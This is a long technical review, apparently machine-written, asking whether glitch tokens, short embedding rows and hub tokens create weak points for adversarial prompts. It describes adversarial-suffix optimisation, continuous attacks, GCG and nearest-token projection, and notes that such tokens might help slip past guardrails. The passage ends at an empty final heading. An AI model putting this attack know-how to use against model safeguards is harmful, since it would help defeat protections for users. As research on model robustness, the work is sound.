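# Does the Geometry of Token Embeddings Create Weak Points for Adversarial Prompts?

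## What token embeddings and adversarial prompts are, and how glitch tokens were found

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It handles text in units called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be words, pieces of words, symbols or single bytes. For each token the model stores a learned vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the table of these vectors is its embedding table. In 2023 two researchers reported that the vectors for certain tokens were in unusual positions in some models, and that related models went badly wrong when those tokens appeared in a prompt. Attackers run optimisation algorithms over the same kind of table to find inputs that make a model misbehave. This raises the separate questions of whether the unusual positions are weak points, whether attacks end up there, and whether a developer could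 find them by looking at the weights. Most of these questions need evidence that the 2023 discovery did not supply.

### From a string to a next-token score

Take the instruction "Repeat back to me the string SolidGoldMagikarp". Before the network does anything, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text up. The tokenizer that OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2, and reused for GPT-3, makes seven tokens of it: six ordinary words and then, as a single unit, " SolidGoldMagikarp". (Most word tokens include the space in front of them. Take the space away and the tokenizer splits the name differently.)

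Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding table. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453 in a vocabulary of 50,257. The model copies that row out of the table and doesn't use the letters after that, so the row contains all the information the network receives about the string. In the smallest GPT-2, each row has 768 numbers, so the whole table has about 38.6 million.

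The network's layers transform the seven vectors and produce a final state vector $h$ at the last position. A second matrix, the unembedding matrix, holds an output vector $u_i$ for every token $i$. The score of token $i$ as the next token is the inner product $s_i = h \cdot u_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so to repeat the name as one token, the model must produce an $h$ that gives token 43,453 the highest score. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* (2023) identifies tokens in GPT-2 for which every possible $h$ gives some other token a higher score, so the model can never emit them at temperature zero.

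Each token has an input vector ($e_i$) and an output vector ($u_i$), which are separate in an untied model and the same row in a tied one ($u_i = e_i$). *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces tying to 2017 work on an older kind of network, where it improved predictions and saved parameters. Tying saves a much larger share of the parameters in small models. The two matrices make up 73.4% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Developers have mostly tied small models and untied large ones. The Qwen3 family ties its tables up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied.

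Training treats the two vectors very differently when a token never occurs. The input vector $e_i$ gets a training signal only when token $i$ is in the text. Otherwise it stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the trainers apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The output vector $u_i$ gets a signal at every step, because the softmax assigns every token a probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to $u_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$, where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ came next and 0 otherwise. For an absent token $y_i$ is always 0, so each step subtracts a small multiple of $h$. As Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*, all untrained tokens therefore drift the same way in the output matrix, away from the model's average output vector. A tied table has only one row for each token, so these updates apply to the input vector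 too.

### Adversarial prompts, and why gradients are awkward for text

An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make a model act against its intended behaviour, for example by answering a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People can write these prompts by hand, or an algorithm can generate them, often as an adversarial suffix, which is a string of optimised tokens added to the end of a request. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, another model or a person. Different judges can disagree about the same output, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which judge was used.

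An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute anything from them, while an attacker without it can only send text and read the reply. The main advantage of white-box access is the gradient, which gives, for every number in every input vector, the direction of change that makes the attacker's target output more likely. By repeatedly adjusting the vectors in those directions, the attacker can make the target output very likely.

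An optimised vector almost never matches a row of the embedding table. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 rows scattered in a 768-dimensional space, nearly all of which is empty. A user of a deployed model can only type text, which the tokenizer turns into row numbers, so they can't enter a vector that lies between rows. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can feed in vectors directly, which researchers call a continuous attack. But a prompt that can be pasted into somebody else's system has to be made of tokens. One way to find those tokens is to replace each optimised vector with the token whose embedding is closest (nearest-token projection). Another, used by the attack Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is to use the gradient only to propose token swaps, then test the swaps on the real model and keep those that help. The layout of the table affects which tokens both methods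 find, because they rank tokens by their distance from a vector or by their inner product with a gradient.

### Strange strings at the centre of the table

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across the glitch tokens while working on this conversion problem, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, and wanted a text version of a technique from image recognition that adjusts an input until a classifier assigns the highest possible probability to a label such as "goldfish". They optimised prompts in the embedding space of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, to make the model produce a chosen completion, and added penalties to keep the vectors close to real tokens. They used "adversarial" for any prompt that forces a chosen output, and were not trying to get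 past safety refusals.

The method depends on related tokens lying near each other, so the pair checked this with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts from a set number of centres, assigns every token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Many clusters made sense. To see what each cluster was about, the pair looked up the token nearest to its centre. Unexpectedly, they kept finding the same handful of strings in run after run, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and these seldom belonged to the clusters whose centres they were closest to.

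The researchers found that many of these tokens were among those nearest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 vectors. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centroid, compared with 1.00 for the average token. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors.

A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings. It could not repeat them, returning "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". Given the same requests, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave evasive replies, spelled out unrelated words, or insulted the user. Its answers sometimes changed between runs even at temperature zero, where they should be fixed. Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the entire vocabulary on that model with repetition prompts, passed the few thousand failures to ChatGPT, and ended with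 374 problem tokens. They judged 133 of these truly weird and 241 "merely confused", such as the fragment "ignty", which ChatGPT completes to "sovereignty".

The tokens became known as glitch tokens, which the wiki entry *Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023) defines as tokens that cause anomalous output. This definition is based on behaviour and doesn't specify where a token's vector lies, which turned out to vary. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), compared three models. It also gave each model three worked examples of copying a string, followed by one of 85 anomalous tokens to copy.

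| Model | Tables | Typical distance of the odd tokens from the centroid | Average over all tokens | Odd tokens repeated | English words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | 1.53 (nearest) | 3.39 | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | 3.33 (farthest) | 1.84 | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-J | untied | 0.06 (nearest) | 1.00 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

In GPT2-xl, the weird tokens are among the farthest from the centroid. The pattern in GPT2-small is also less clear than the table suggests, since four of the twenty tokens farthest from its centroid, including "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", are on the pair's own list of weird tokens. The pair wondered whether closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. The repetition figures are consistent with that idea but only suggest it, because they come from three models that differ in many other ways. The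 pair also could not measure the geometry of the GPT-3 models that behaved so wildly, because their embedding data were not public, so the only link to the models they did measure was a shared tokenizer.

### Tokens without training text

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation that has held up. OpenAI built the vocabulary from one body of text and trained the model on another, more carefully selected one. The vocabulary came from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token. If a string is very common in the first body of text but rare in the second, it gets a token, but the model gets almost no training on that token. The algorithm also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates, which is why " TheNitrome" has its own entry as well as " TheNitromeFan".

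Several of the strings turned out to be Reddit usernames. Watkins and Rumbelow (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced some to the leaderboard of r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that the user probably behind that token had made 163,477 posts there. Those posts contain a lot of text for a tokenizer to count but very little for a model to learn from.

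Better evidence comes from models that share a tokenizer but not their training data. Land and Bartolo used each model's weights to pick the 2% of tokens that looked most likely to be under-trained, then tested whether the model could be prompted to repeat them. GPT-2 XL failed on 67 of 999 candidates. GPT-J uses the same tokenizer, but its training text differs more from the tokenizer's, and it failed on 200. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer allows a cleaner comparison. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and failed on 10 of 993 candidates, while OLMo, which reuses that tokenizer, failed on 178. These models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch explanation predicts this pattern. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

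"Missing from the training data" is a little too strong for many of the tokens, though. Lao Mein (2024), in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, found a source for almost every token on the published lists, partly by searching OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Some tokens never occur in OpenWebText, while others occur rarely or only in a very peculiar context.

### The tied-weights objection

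Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the geometric findings were partly an artefact of GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output embeddings. A token that never occurs provides no training signal on the input side, but training constantly pushes the output side to make it improbable, and that determines where its row ends up. On this view, the clusters in GPT-2 mostly reflect how the model avoids predicting junk tokens, and one should not expect to find them in GPT-3, because Nanda understood from someone who had worked on it that it uses separate tables.

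Another commenter pointed to GPT-J as a test case, which partly supports the objection. GPT-J is untied (Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the setting), but its odd tokens cluster more tightly around the centroid than GPT-2's, so tying is not necessary for the pattern. The cause may still differ between tied and untied models. In Nanda's account of the untied case, unused vectors stay near their small random starting values, which would also produce a tight cluster. Tying also doesn't determine the direction of the pattern, since GPT2-small and GPT2-xl are both tied and their odd tokens mostly lie on opposite sides of the average. Nanda's account allows for this difference because a model can make a token improbable with either a tiny output vector and a negative bias or a long vector that points the wrong way.

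Lopardo and colleagues have since tested the general mechanism. When they trained a tied one-billion-parameter OLMo model, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared table in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. After training, the tied table was more similar to the output matrix of an untied version of the model (average cosine similarity 0.72 after a linear alignment) than to its input matrix (0.53). Multiplying the input gradients by five shifted the table slightly in the expected direction. They ran each setting only once and did not study GPT-2 or glitch tokens, so Nanda's explanation of the GPT-2 clusters is plausible but unproven. An odd position in a tied table may therefore reflect the token's role as an output, whereas an attacker uses the token as an input.

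### Four claims in one question

To say that the geometry of the embedding table creates weak points for adversarial prompts is to claim four things:

1. The table contains anomalous tokens.
2. Adversarial prompts land on those tokens more often than chance would predict.
3. Landing there makes the attack work better.
4. An audit of the table can find the dangerous tokens before an attacker does.

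Each of these claims can be true without the next. A table may hold hundreds of barely trained tokens that no optimiser ever selects. An optimiser may often select such tokens even though ordinary tokens in the same positions would have worked just as well for the attacker. This could happen, for instance, if their vectors lie close to all the others, so that an algorithm that rounds a vector to its nearest token tends to pick them. And if glitch tokens do help, the most helpful ones may have unremarkable vectors, so inspecting the weights would miss them.

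There is strong evidence that anomalous tokens exist. Rumbelow and Watkins found them in 2023 while looking up cluster centres, and Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in every model for which they report results. The 2023 discovery provides almost no evidence about attacks, because it doesn't show how often optimised prompts contain such tokens. Land and Bartolo mention that these tokens might help someone get round a model's guardrails by pushing the model outside the range of its training. However, they tested whether a model can repeat a token, and a model that cannot repeat a Reddit username may still refuse a harmful request that contains it.

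## Measurements of the embedding table: shared directions, short vectors and hub tokens

After 2023, researchers began to measure whole embedding tables instead of collecting odd strings. They repeatedly found three properties: rows that share a common direction, rows that are unusually short, and rows that are the nearest neighbour of thousands of others. The measurements support a single explanation, that training missed the token, for a few hundred rows in some tables, but contradict it for many others. The distinction between the properties matters to both attackers and auditors, because an algorithm that rounds vectors to tokens depends on which rows are neighbours, while Land and Bartolo's audit of untied tables ranks tokens by vector length.

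### Shared directions

Anisotropy is uneven spread over the available directions. The most common measurement is the average cosine between pairs of rows,

$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{V(V-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens. In practice a random sample of pairs is enough. The average is close to 0 if the rows point in random directions and close to 1 if they all lie in a narrow cone. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) describes this measure alongside another, which asks whether a few axes account for most of the variance. To compute it, one subtracts the mean row $\mu$ from every row, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_D$ of the covariance matrix, and takes the share of the top $m$, $(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m)/(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)$. In a perfectly even table with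 768 dimensions, each direction would carry about 0.13% of the variance.

These measures can give different results for the same table. If every row contains the same large component, all the cosines go up, but the variance shares don't change, because subtracting the mean removes that component. When all rows have the same length $\rho$, the average cosine in a large table is $\|\mu\|^2/\rho^2$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, credit Biś and colleagues (2021) with showing that the shift of the mean accounts for most of the unevenness, and that the rows appear spread almost perfectly evenly across directions when measured from $\mu$. In a 125-million-parameter model that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained on 20 billion tokens, the mean row was 82% as long as the average row. With equal row lengths, that would be an average cosine of about 0.67.

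So the rows of a typical tied table form a fairly round cloud whose centre is some way from the origin. A row's length is its distance from the origin, which may not indicate how close it is to the centre of the cloud.

### Hub tokens

Hubness concerns neighbours. For each row $x$, let $N_k(x)$ be the number of other rows that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always exactly $k$, since each row has $k$ places to give out. What varies is how evenly the places fall, and the usual summary is the skewness of the counts,

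$$\text{skew}(N_k) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{N_k(x) - k}{\sigma}\right)^3,$$

with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the counts. A symmetric distribution has a skew of 0. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, regard 3 as already high. One can also count the rows that never appear in anyone's list, or check how often the top 1% of rows appear compared with the average. *GICDM* (2026) computes both for random Gaussian points and finds that hubness increases with the number of dimensions.

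Hubs arise in high dimensions because distances become nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 3 dimensions the distances range widely, but in 300 dimensions most are around 25 and none is below 20. A slightly smaller distance is then enough to make a point the nearest neighbour, and points near the centre are slightly closer to the others on average. The average squared distance from a point $h$ to the rows of the table is $\|h - \mu\|^2 + s^2$, where $\mu$ is the centroid of the rows and $s^2$ is their average squared distance from it. This average is therefore smallest for the points closest to the centroid.

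The advantage can be large for short rows. If most rows have length $\rho$ and point in unrelated directions, two of them are about $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart, but a very short row is only about $\rho$ from each of them, which is 29% closer. Real tokens don't all point in unrelated directions, since " cat" and " dog" have similar rows, so it takes a measurement to show whether short rows are closer than other rows in practice. The argument also assumes that the centroid is near the origin. If the whole cloud has shifted, a short row may not be central.

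### Removing the shortest rows

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, tested this through its effect on a different measurement. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which points vary locally: a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. The TwoNN estimator computes it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to each row's two nearest neighbours,

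$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

A second estimator, MLE-5, uses five neighbours in a similar way. If a row's nearest neighbours are all hub rows at almost the same distance, $r_2/r_1$ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the estimate becomes very large. A typical ratio of 1.05 gives a dimension of about 20, while a ratio of 1.002 gives about 500.

Quemy ranked the rows of eleven input tables, from GPT-2 to the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, by length, deleted the shortest tenth of each, and estimated the dimension again. As controls, Quemy separately deleted a random tenth, the longest tenth, and the tenth farthest from the centroid. Quemy also added two larger Pythia models to compare with Kataiwa and colleagues (2025), who found that the dimension of Pythia's tables grows with model size. The figures below are from MLE-5, and the correlation is between a row's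 length and the token's frequency in a Wikipedia corpus.

| Model | Tables | Rows below half the median length | Correlation of length with frequency | Estimated dimension | After deleting the shortest tenth | After rescaling all rows to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | 0 | −0.46 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | tied | 0 | −0.08 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemma-4 | tied | 0 | −0.01 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
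| Pythia-160M | untied | 281 | +0.38 | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | untied | 634 | +0.51 | 122 | 17 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | untied | 1,235 | −0.29 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| K3 | untied | 1,208 | +0.50 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | untied | 1,599 | +0.15 | 71 | 18 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | untied | 3,924 | +0.39 | 754 | 74 | 34 |

In eight of the eleven tables, deleting the short rows cut the estimate by between 41% and 90%. Deleting a random tenth of the rows raised it by 6% to 10%, as expected from thinning out the points, and deleting the longest tenth changed it by between −4% and +39%. Kataiwa and colleagues had reported that the estimate grew with model size for Pythia, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. This growth mostly disappeared without the short rows, and all six Pythia models fell between 9.5 and 17.

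A few short rows are enough to distort the estimate. When Quemy put a random quarter of the deleted rows back into Pythia-160M's table, the estimate rose from 10 to 26, almost its original value. Restoring the 27 padding rows without the other short rows had the same effect. Developers add padding rows to round up the size of the table, and no text can select them. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99.7% of the rows outside the shortest tenth have their nearest neighbour within it.

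Rescaling every row to the same length, without deleting any, also removed the inflation in nearly every table, which is good evidence that length causes the inflation. GLM-4.7 is an exception because it has 485 nearly zero rows that point the same way, so rescaling moves them to almost the same point and creates a new hub there.

This careful, well-controlled experiment establishes that short rows dominate Euclidean neighbour lists in many untied tables, but it measures only geometry. These hubs give a clear reason to expect trouble when an algorithm replaces a vector with its nearest token, but they don't make the model behave differently when a hub token appears in a prompt.

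### The manifold dispute

A year earlier, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, had drawn a much stronger conclusion from similar measurements. A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point. Many methods for analysing neural networks assume that data lie on a manifold with gentle curvature. To test this for tokens, Robinson and colleagues counted the other tokens within a radius $r$ of a given token. On a $d$-dimensional manifold the count grows like $r^d$, so its logarithm plotted against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against the manifold hypothesis at that token. An increase in slope is also evidence against a looser alternative, the fibre bundle, which allows one dimension at short range and a smaller one further out.

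For GPT-2, they found a median short-range dimension of 389, with quartiles at 20 and 531. They argued that a manifold's dimension cannot vary so much from place to place. The formal tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and at between 33 and 54 tokens in Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They predicted that a prompt containing one of these tokens would get less stable answers than an equivalent prompt without it. If true, this would be a very direct link between geometry and weak points, but they left testing it on actual prompts to future work.

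Quemy ran their released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. With the full embedding table, the median short-range dimension was 507, and 82% of tokens were above 300. When the tenth of rows with the shortest vectors was removed, the median fell to 41 and no token was above 300. At longer range, where the hub rows had never been among the relevant neighbours, the median changed much less, from 46 to 57. The number of tokens formally rejected went from three to two.

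The argument from widely varying dimension no longer works for GPT-2, because the variation came mostly from a hub. The results of the slope tests at individual tokens still hold, and Quemy has no explanation for them. Robinson and colleagues note that a rejection in these tests could reflect a sharp bend in a manifold instead of a true break. The correction also helps another of their results. They proved that breaks in the token space generically carry through to a model's output if, among other conditions, the space fits inside a manifold with less than half as many dimensions as the embedding vectors. GPT-2 narrowly missed this condition with a dimension of 389 out of 768, but would easily meet it with the corrected figure of 41.

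None of these measurements identifies glitch tokens specifically. The irregular tokens in GPT-2 are tokens that begin a word, and the tokens that failed the fibre bundle test include ordinary words with more than one use, such as "affect" and "monitor".

### How rows become short

The simplest cause is that a token never occurs in the training text, which in an untied model leaves its input row to weight decay alone. With learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the row's length after $T$ steps is

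$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda).$$

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this formula on OLMoE, whose training corpus is public. Under the model's published training schedule, an unused row should shrink by a factor of roughly $e^{26}$ to $e^{27}$, to a few trillionths of its starting length. Of the table's 251 nearly zero rows, 250 have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus.

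Tied tables lack these very short rows because gradients from the output side keep every row at a normal length. Liu and colleagues searched 291 public model repositories for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input rows are shorter than one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. These tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, fragments of code and chat markers. Of the 979 they sampled, 92% had output rows of normal length.

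Quemy offers the same explanation for the three tied tables in the trim experiment, none of which has a row shorter than half the median length. Gemma-4 isn't really evidence for it, because all its rows have the same length by construction. Only GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B are left as evidence from that experiment, so most of the support comes from Liu and colleagues' larger survey.

A nearly zero row also gives the network almost no input signal. In a standard Transformer this does little harm in the middle of a text, because the first attention layer adds information from earlier tokens at that position. In some newer designs that replace attention with gated memory, the gradient at such a token grows by more than thirty orders of magnitude, and training silently discards the whole batch.

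### Length and token frequency

For tokens that do occur, vector length is less regularly related to frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured this relationship in four open models, using bytes that never occur in valid text as a control group. The models' vocabularies include all 256 bytes as tokens so that the tokenizer can encode any string, but thirteen of these bytes cannot appear in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and so never occur in valid training text. In all four models, these thirteen are the only non-ASCII bytes whose vectors are far shorter than those of trained tokens.

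In Qwen3.8-27B, the median vector length is 0.93 for ordinary tokens and 0.23 for padding rows, which were never used in training. Even very rare tokens, which appear about once in every 180 million tokens of text, have a typical length of 0.78, more than three times that of the padding rows. Length rises with frequency to 1.11 for tokens that appear about once in every 5,600, then falls slightly to 1.05 for the most common tokens. The pattern differs in other models. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, length peaks at 0.96 and falls to 0.79 for very common tokens, while in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash it has no visible peak.

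The correlation between length and frequency also depends on the text used to count token frequencies. For Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.68 from a mixture of web text, code and conversation in 33 languages. Quemy obtained 0.39 for the same model from a Wikipedia corpus that contains a quarter of the model's vocabulary.

Input rows change slowly at first, which may partly explain why rare tokens stay close to where they started. Lopardo and colleagues followed an untied OLMo model and found that after 20,000 steps its input rows still had an average cosine of 0.87 with their starting values, against 0.56 for its output rows. At 10,000 steps, the input rows all had lengths of roughly 0.8 to 1.0, whatever the token's frequency. The lengths of the output rows, and of the rows in a tied model, already increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the sample text, then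 declined.

### Representation degeneration and the Adam optimiser

The output side also produces the shared direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traces the idea to Gao and colleagues (2019), who observed that token embeddings drift into a narrow cone during training and grow more similar, which they named the representation degeneration problem. The usual explanation is that the output gradient $(p_i - y_i)h$ moves the correct token's row towards $h$ and every other row away from it. Since each token is incorrect in the vast majority of contexts, all the rows seem to get pushed the same way.

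Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities $p_i$ sum to 1, and so do the labels $y_i$, so the gradients for all the rows sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the one large move towards $h$ exactly balances the many small moves away from it, and the mean row does not change.

The balance fails because developers normally train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt{v_i}$, where $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that $v_i$ is roughly proportional to how often token $i$ occurs. A token that is 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient. This amplifies the effect of the small gradients on rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the whole cloud of embeddings shifts.

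They tested the explanation by changing only this part. Their modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, uses the average of $v_i$ over the vocabulary for every row. In the 125-million-parameter model, the length of the mean row fell from 82% to 3% of the average row's length. The correlation between a token's frequency and its row's length went from −0.66 to +0.77, and it also changed from negative to positive in every other model they trained, the largest of which had 2.6 billion parameters. Coupled Adam also slightly improved the models' predictions when there was enough training data. But *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* notes that other attempts to even out these spaces have helped in some cases and done nothing or caused harm in others.

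The negative correlation under standard Adam probably explains why GPT-2's shortest rows belong to frequent tokens, as Quemy found. If short rows were undertrained, one would expect them to belong to rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's small models, which copy GPT-2's architecture and tokenizer, have the same pattern. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shortest rows also belong to frequent tokens, and its tables are untied, so pressure from the output side can't be the reason in that model.

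### Short, hub and under-trained tokens

The three groups overlap only partly because their causes differ. The overlap is clearest in the extreme cases. Padding rows, the thirteen impossible bytes and OLMoE's 251 nearly zero rows are all short because they received no useful training, and in an untied table such rows are very likely to be hubs.

The rest of the shortest tenth of a table's rows is a mixed group. For Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, whose developers published the untrained starting weights, Quemy compared the short rows with their initial values and found an average cosine of 0.02. The short rows had turned as far from their starting directions as the other rows. Weight decay shrinks a vector without turning it, so these tokens must have received gradients, though they may have had less training than others.

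An under-trained token doesn't have to have a short vector, either. In Gemma-4 all token vectors have the same length, so length can't distinguish trained tokens from untrained ones. In GPT-2, only about half of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed by prompting have vectors in the shortest tenth. This is why they don't use length for tied models. Instead, they average the output rows of a few tokens that are certain to be unused, and look for other tokens whose rows point in the same direction.

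Finally, a token must be central to be a hub, and what makes a token central varies between models. In GPT-2, the rows that inflated the dimension estimates were mostly common tokens, while in Qwen3.8-27B they include thousands of rows less than half the median length. An attack that repeatedly selects hub tokens could therefore be selecting barely trained strings in one model and everyday words in another.

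### Hubs in next-token prediction

Studies also use "hub" for a different property, being a token that a model often predicts. Nielsen and colleagues used $1 - p(y \mid x)$ as a kind of distance between a context $x$ and a token $y$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the next-token probability that the model computes from its output rows, and asked which tokens are near many contexts. They proved that this distance is free of the concentration that creates accidental hubs, unless the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to all tokens.

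There are still plenty of hubs. Across five models and three sets of 50,000 short passages, the skew of $N_{10}$ was always above 40, and every model had at least one token among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. The hubs include "the", "and", the comma and the line break. Tokens that were more common in the source of the passages were more often hubs, and the hubs changed with the type of text. Hubs were also good guesses. On passages from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't.

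Nielsen and colleagues then compared the output rows with each other using Euclidean distance and found different hubs. Pythia's hubs were long runs of spaces, and the hubs of OPT, an open model from Meta, included a placeholder called "madeupword0000". How often a token was a hub did not correlate with its frequency. So the same output matrix can have "the" as a hub under one comparison and an unused placeholder under another.

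## Theory: when converting a vector to its nearest token should favour hub tokens

Quemy's hubs are the nearest neighbours of existing rows in the table, whereas an attacker's optimised vector is a new point between the rows. Whether that vector is converted to a hub token depends on its length, its direction and the matching rule. For plain Euclidean distance, a short calculation predicts that most vectors of ordinary length will be converted to hubs. The same calculation predicts that this won't happen in several of the best-known attacks, because they use other matching rules.

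### The distance condition

Let $v$ be the optimised vector and $r$ its length. An ordinary token has a row $e$ of length $R$, whose cosine with $v$ is $c$. A hub token has a much shorter row $u$, of length $s$. The squared distances are

$$\|v-e\|^2 = r^2 + R^2 - 2rRc, \qquad \|v-u\|^2 = r^2 + s^2 - 2\,v\cdot u.$$

Suppose $v\cdot u$ is negligible, either because $u$ is very short or because it is roughly at right angles to $v$. Then the ordinary token is closer only if

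$$c > \frac{R^2 - s^2}{2rR}.$$

The hub row can be the nearest to $v$ without resembling it. An ordinary row is farther from the origin, so it is nearer to $v$ than the hub only if its direction is close enough to that of $v$. If the hub is at the origin and $v$ is as long as the ordinary row, the cosine threshold is 0.5, so the ordinary row must lie within 60 degrees of $v$.

That is a lot to ask in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. Among $V$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the largest cosine with a given vector is about $\sqrt{2\ln V/D}$. The table of Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers, which gives 0.07. If the optimiser has moved $v$ in a direction unrelated to any real token, the best ordinary token offers 0.07 where it needs 0.5. The hub keeps winning until $v$ is about seven times as long as an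 ordinary row. (The formula runs slightly high at this size. The typical maximum is nearer 0.064, which puts the crossover just under eight.)

| Length of the optimised vector | Cosine needed to beat a hub at the origin | Cosine needed to beat a hub a quarter as long as an ordinary row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5R | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2R | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 7R | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| 13R | 0.038 | 0.036 |

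If the vector being converted is less than half as long as an ordinary token's embedding, a hub at the origin will always be closer to it than any ordinary token, which would need a cosine similarity above 1 to be the nearest.

Short rows can have an advantage even when they aren't at the origin, and they rarely are. In Qwen3.8-27B, Quemy found that the row at the shortest percentile is 39% as long as the median row. This gives a threshold of 0.42 at $r = R$, and the row keeps its advantage until $v$ is about six times the ordinary length. In GPT-2, the corresponding row is 75% as long as the median. The threshold is then only 0.22, compared with a best chance cosine of 0.17, and the advantage is gone once $v$ is 1.3 times the ordinary length. So the prediction is strong for some untied tables and marginal for GPT-2, at least when lengths are measured from the origin.

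Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, reached a similar result for programs that map a vector, such as that of a foreign word, into a space of labels and look up the nearest label. If the mapped vectors average to zero, the labels nearest the origin tend to be hubs. They also proved that ridge regression, a common way to learn the mapping, shrinks the mapped vectors relative to the labels, and argued that this makes hubs worse. This is consistent with the condition above, since a smaller $r$ raises the threshold. However, their result is an average over many queries and assumes a mean of zero, which an attacker's vectors may not have.

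### Directions and lengths of trained vectors

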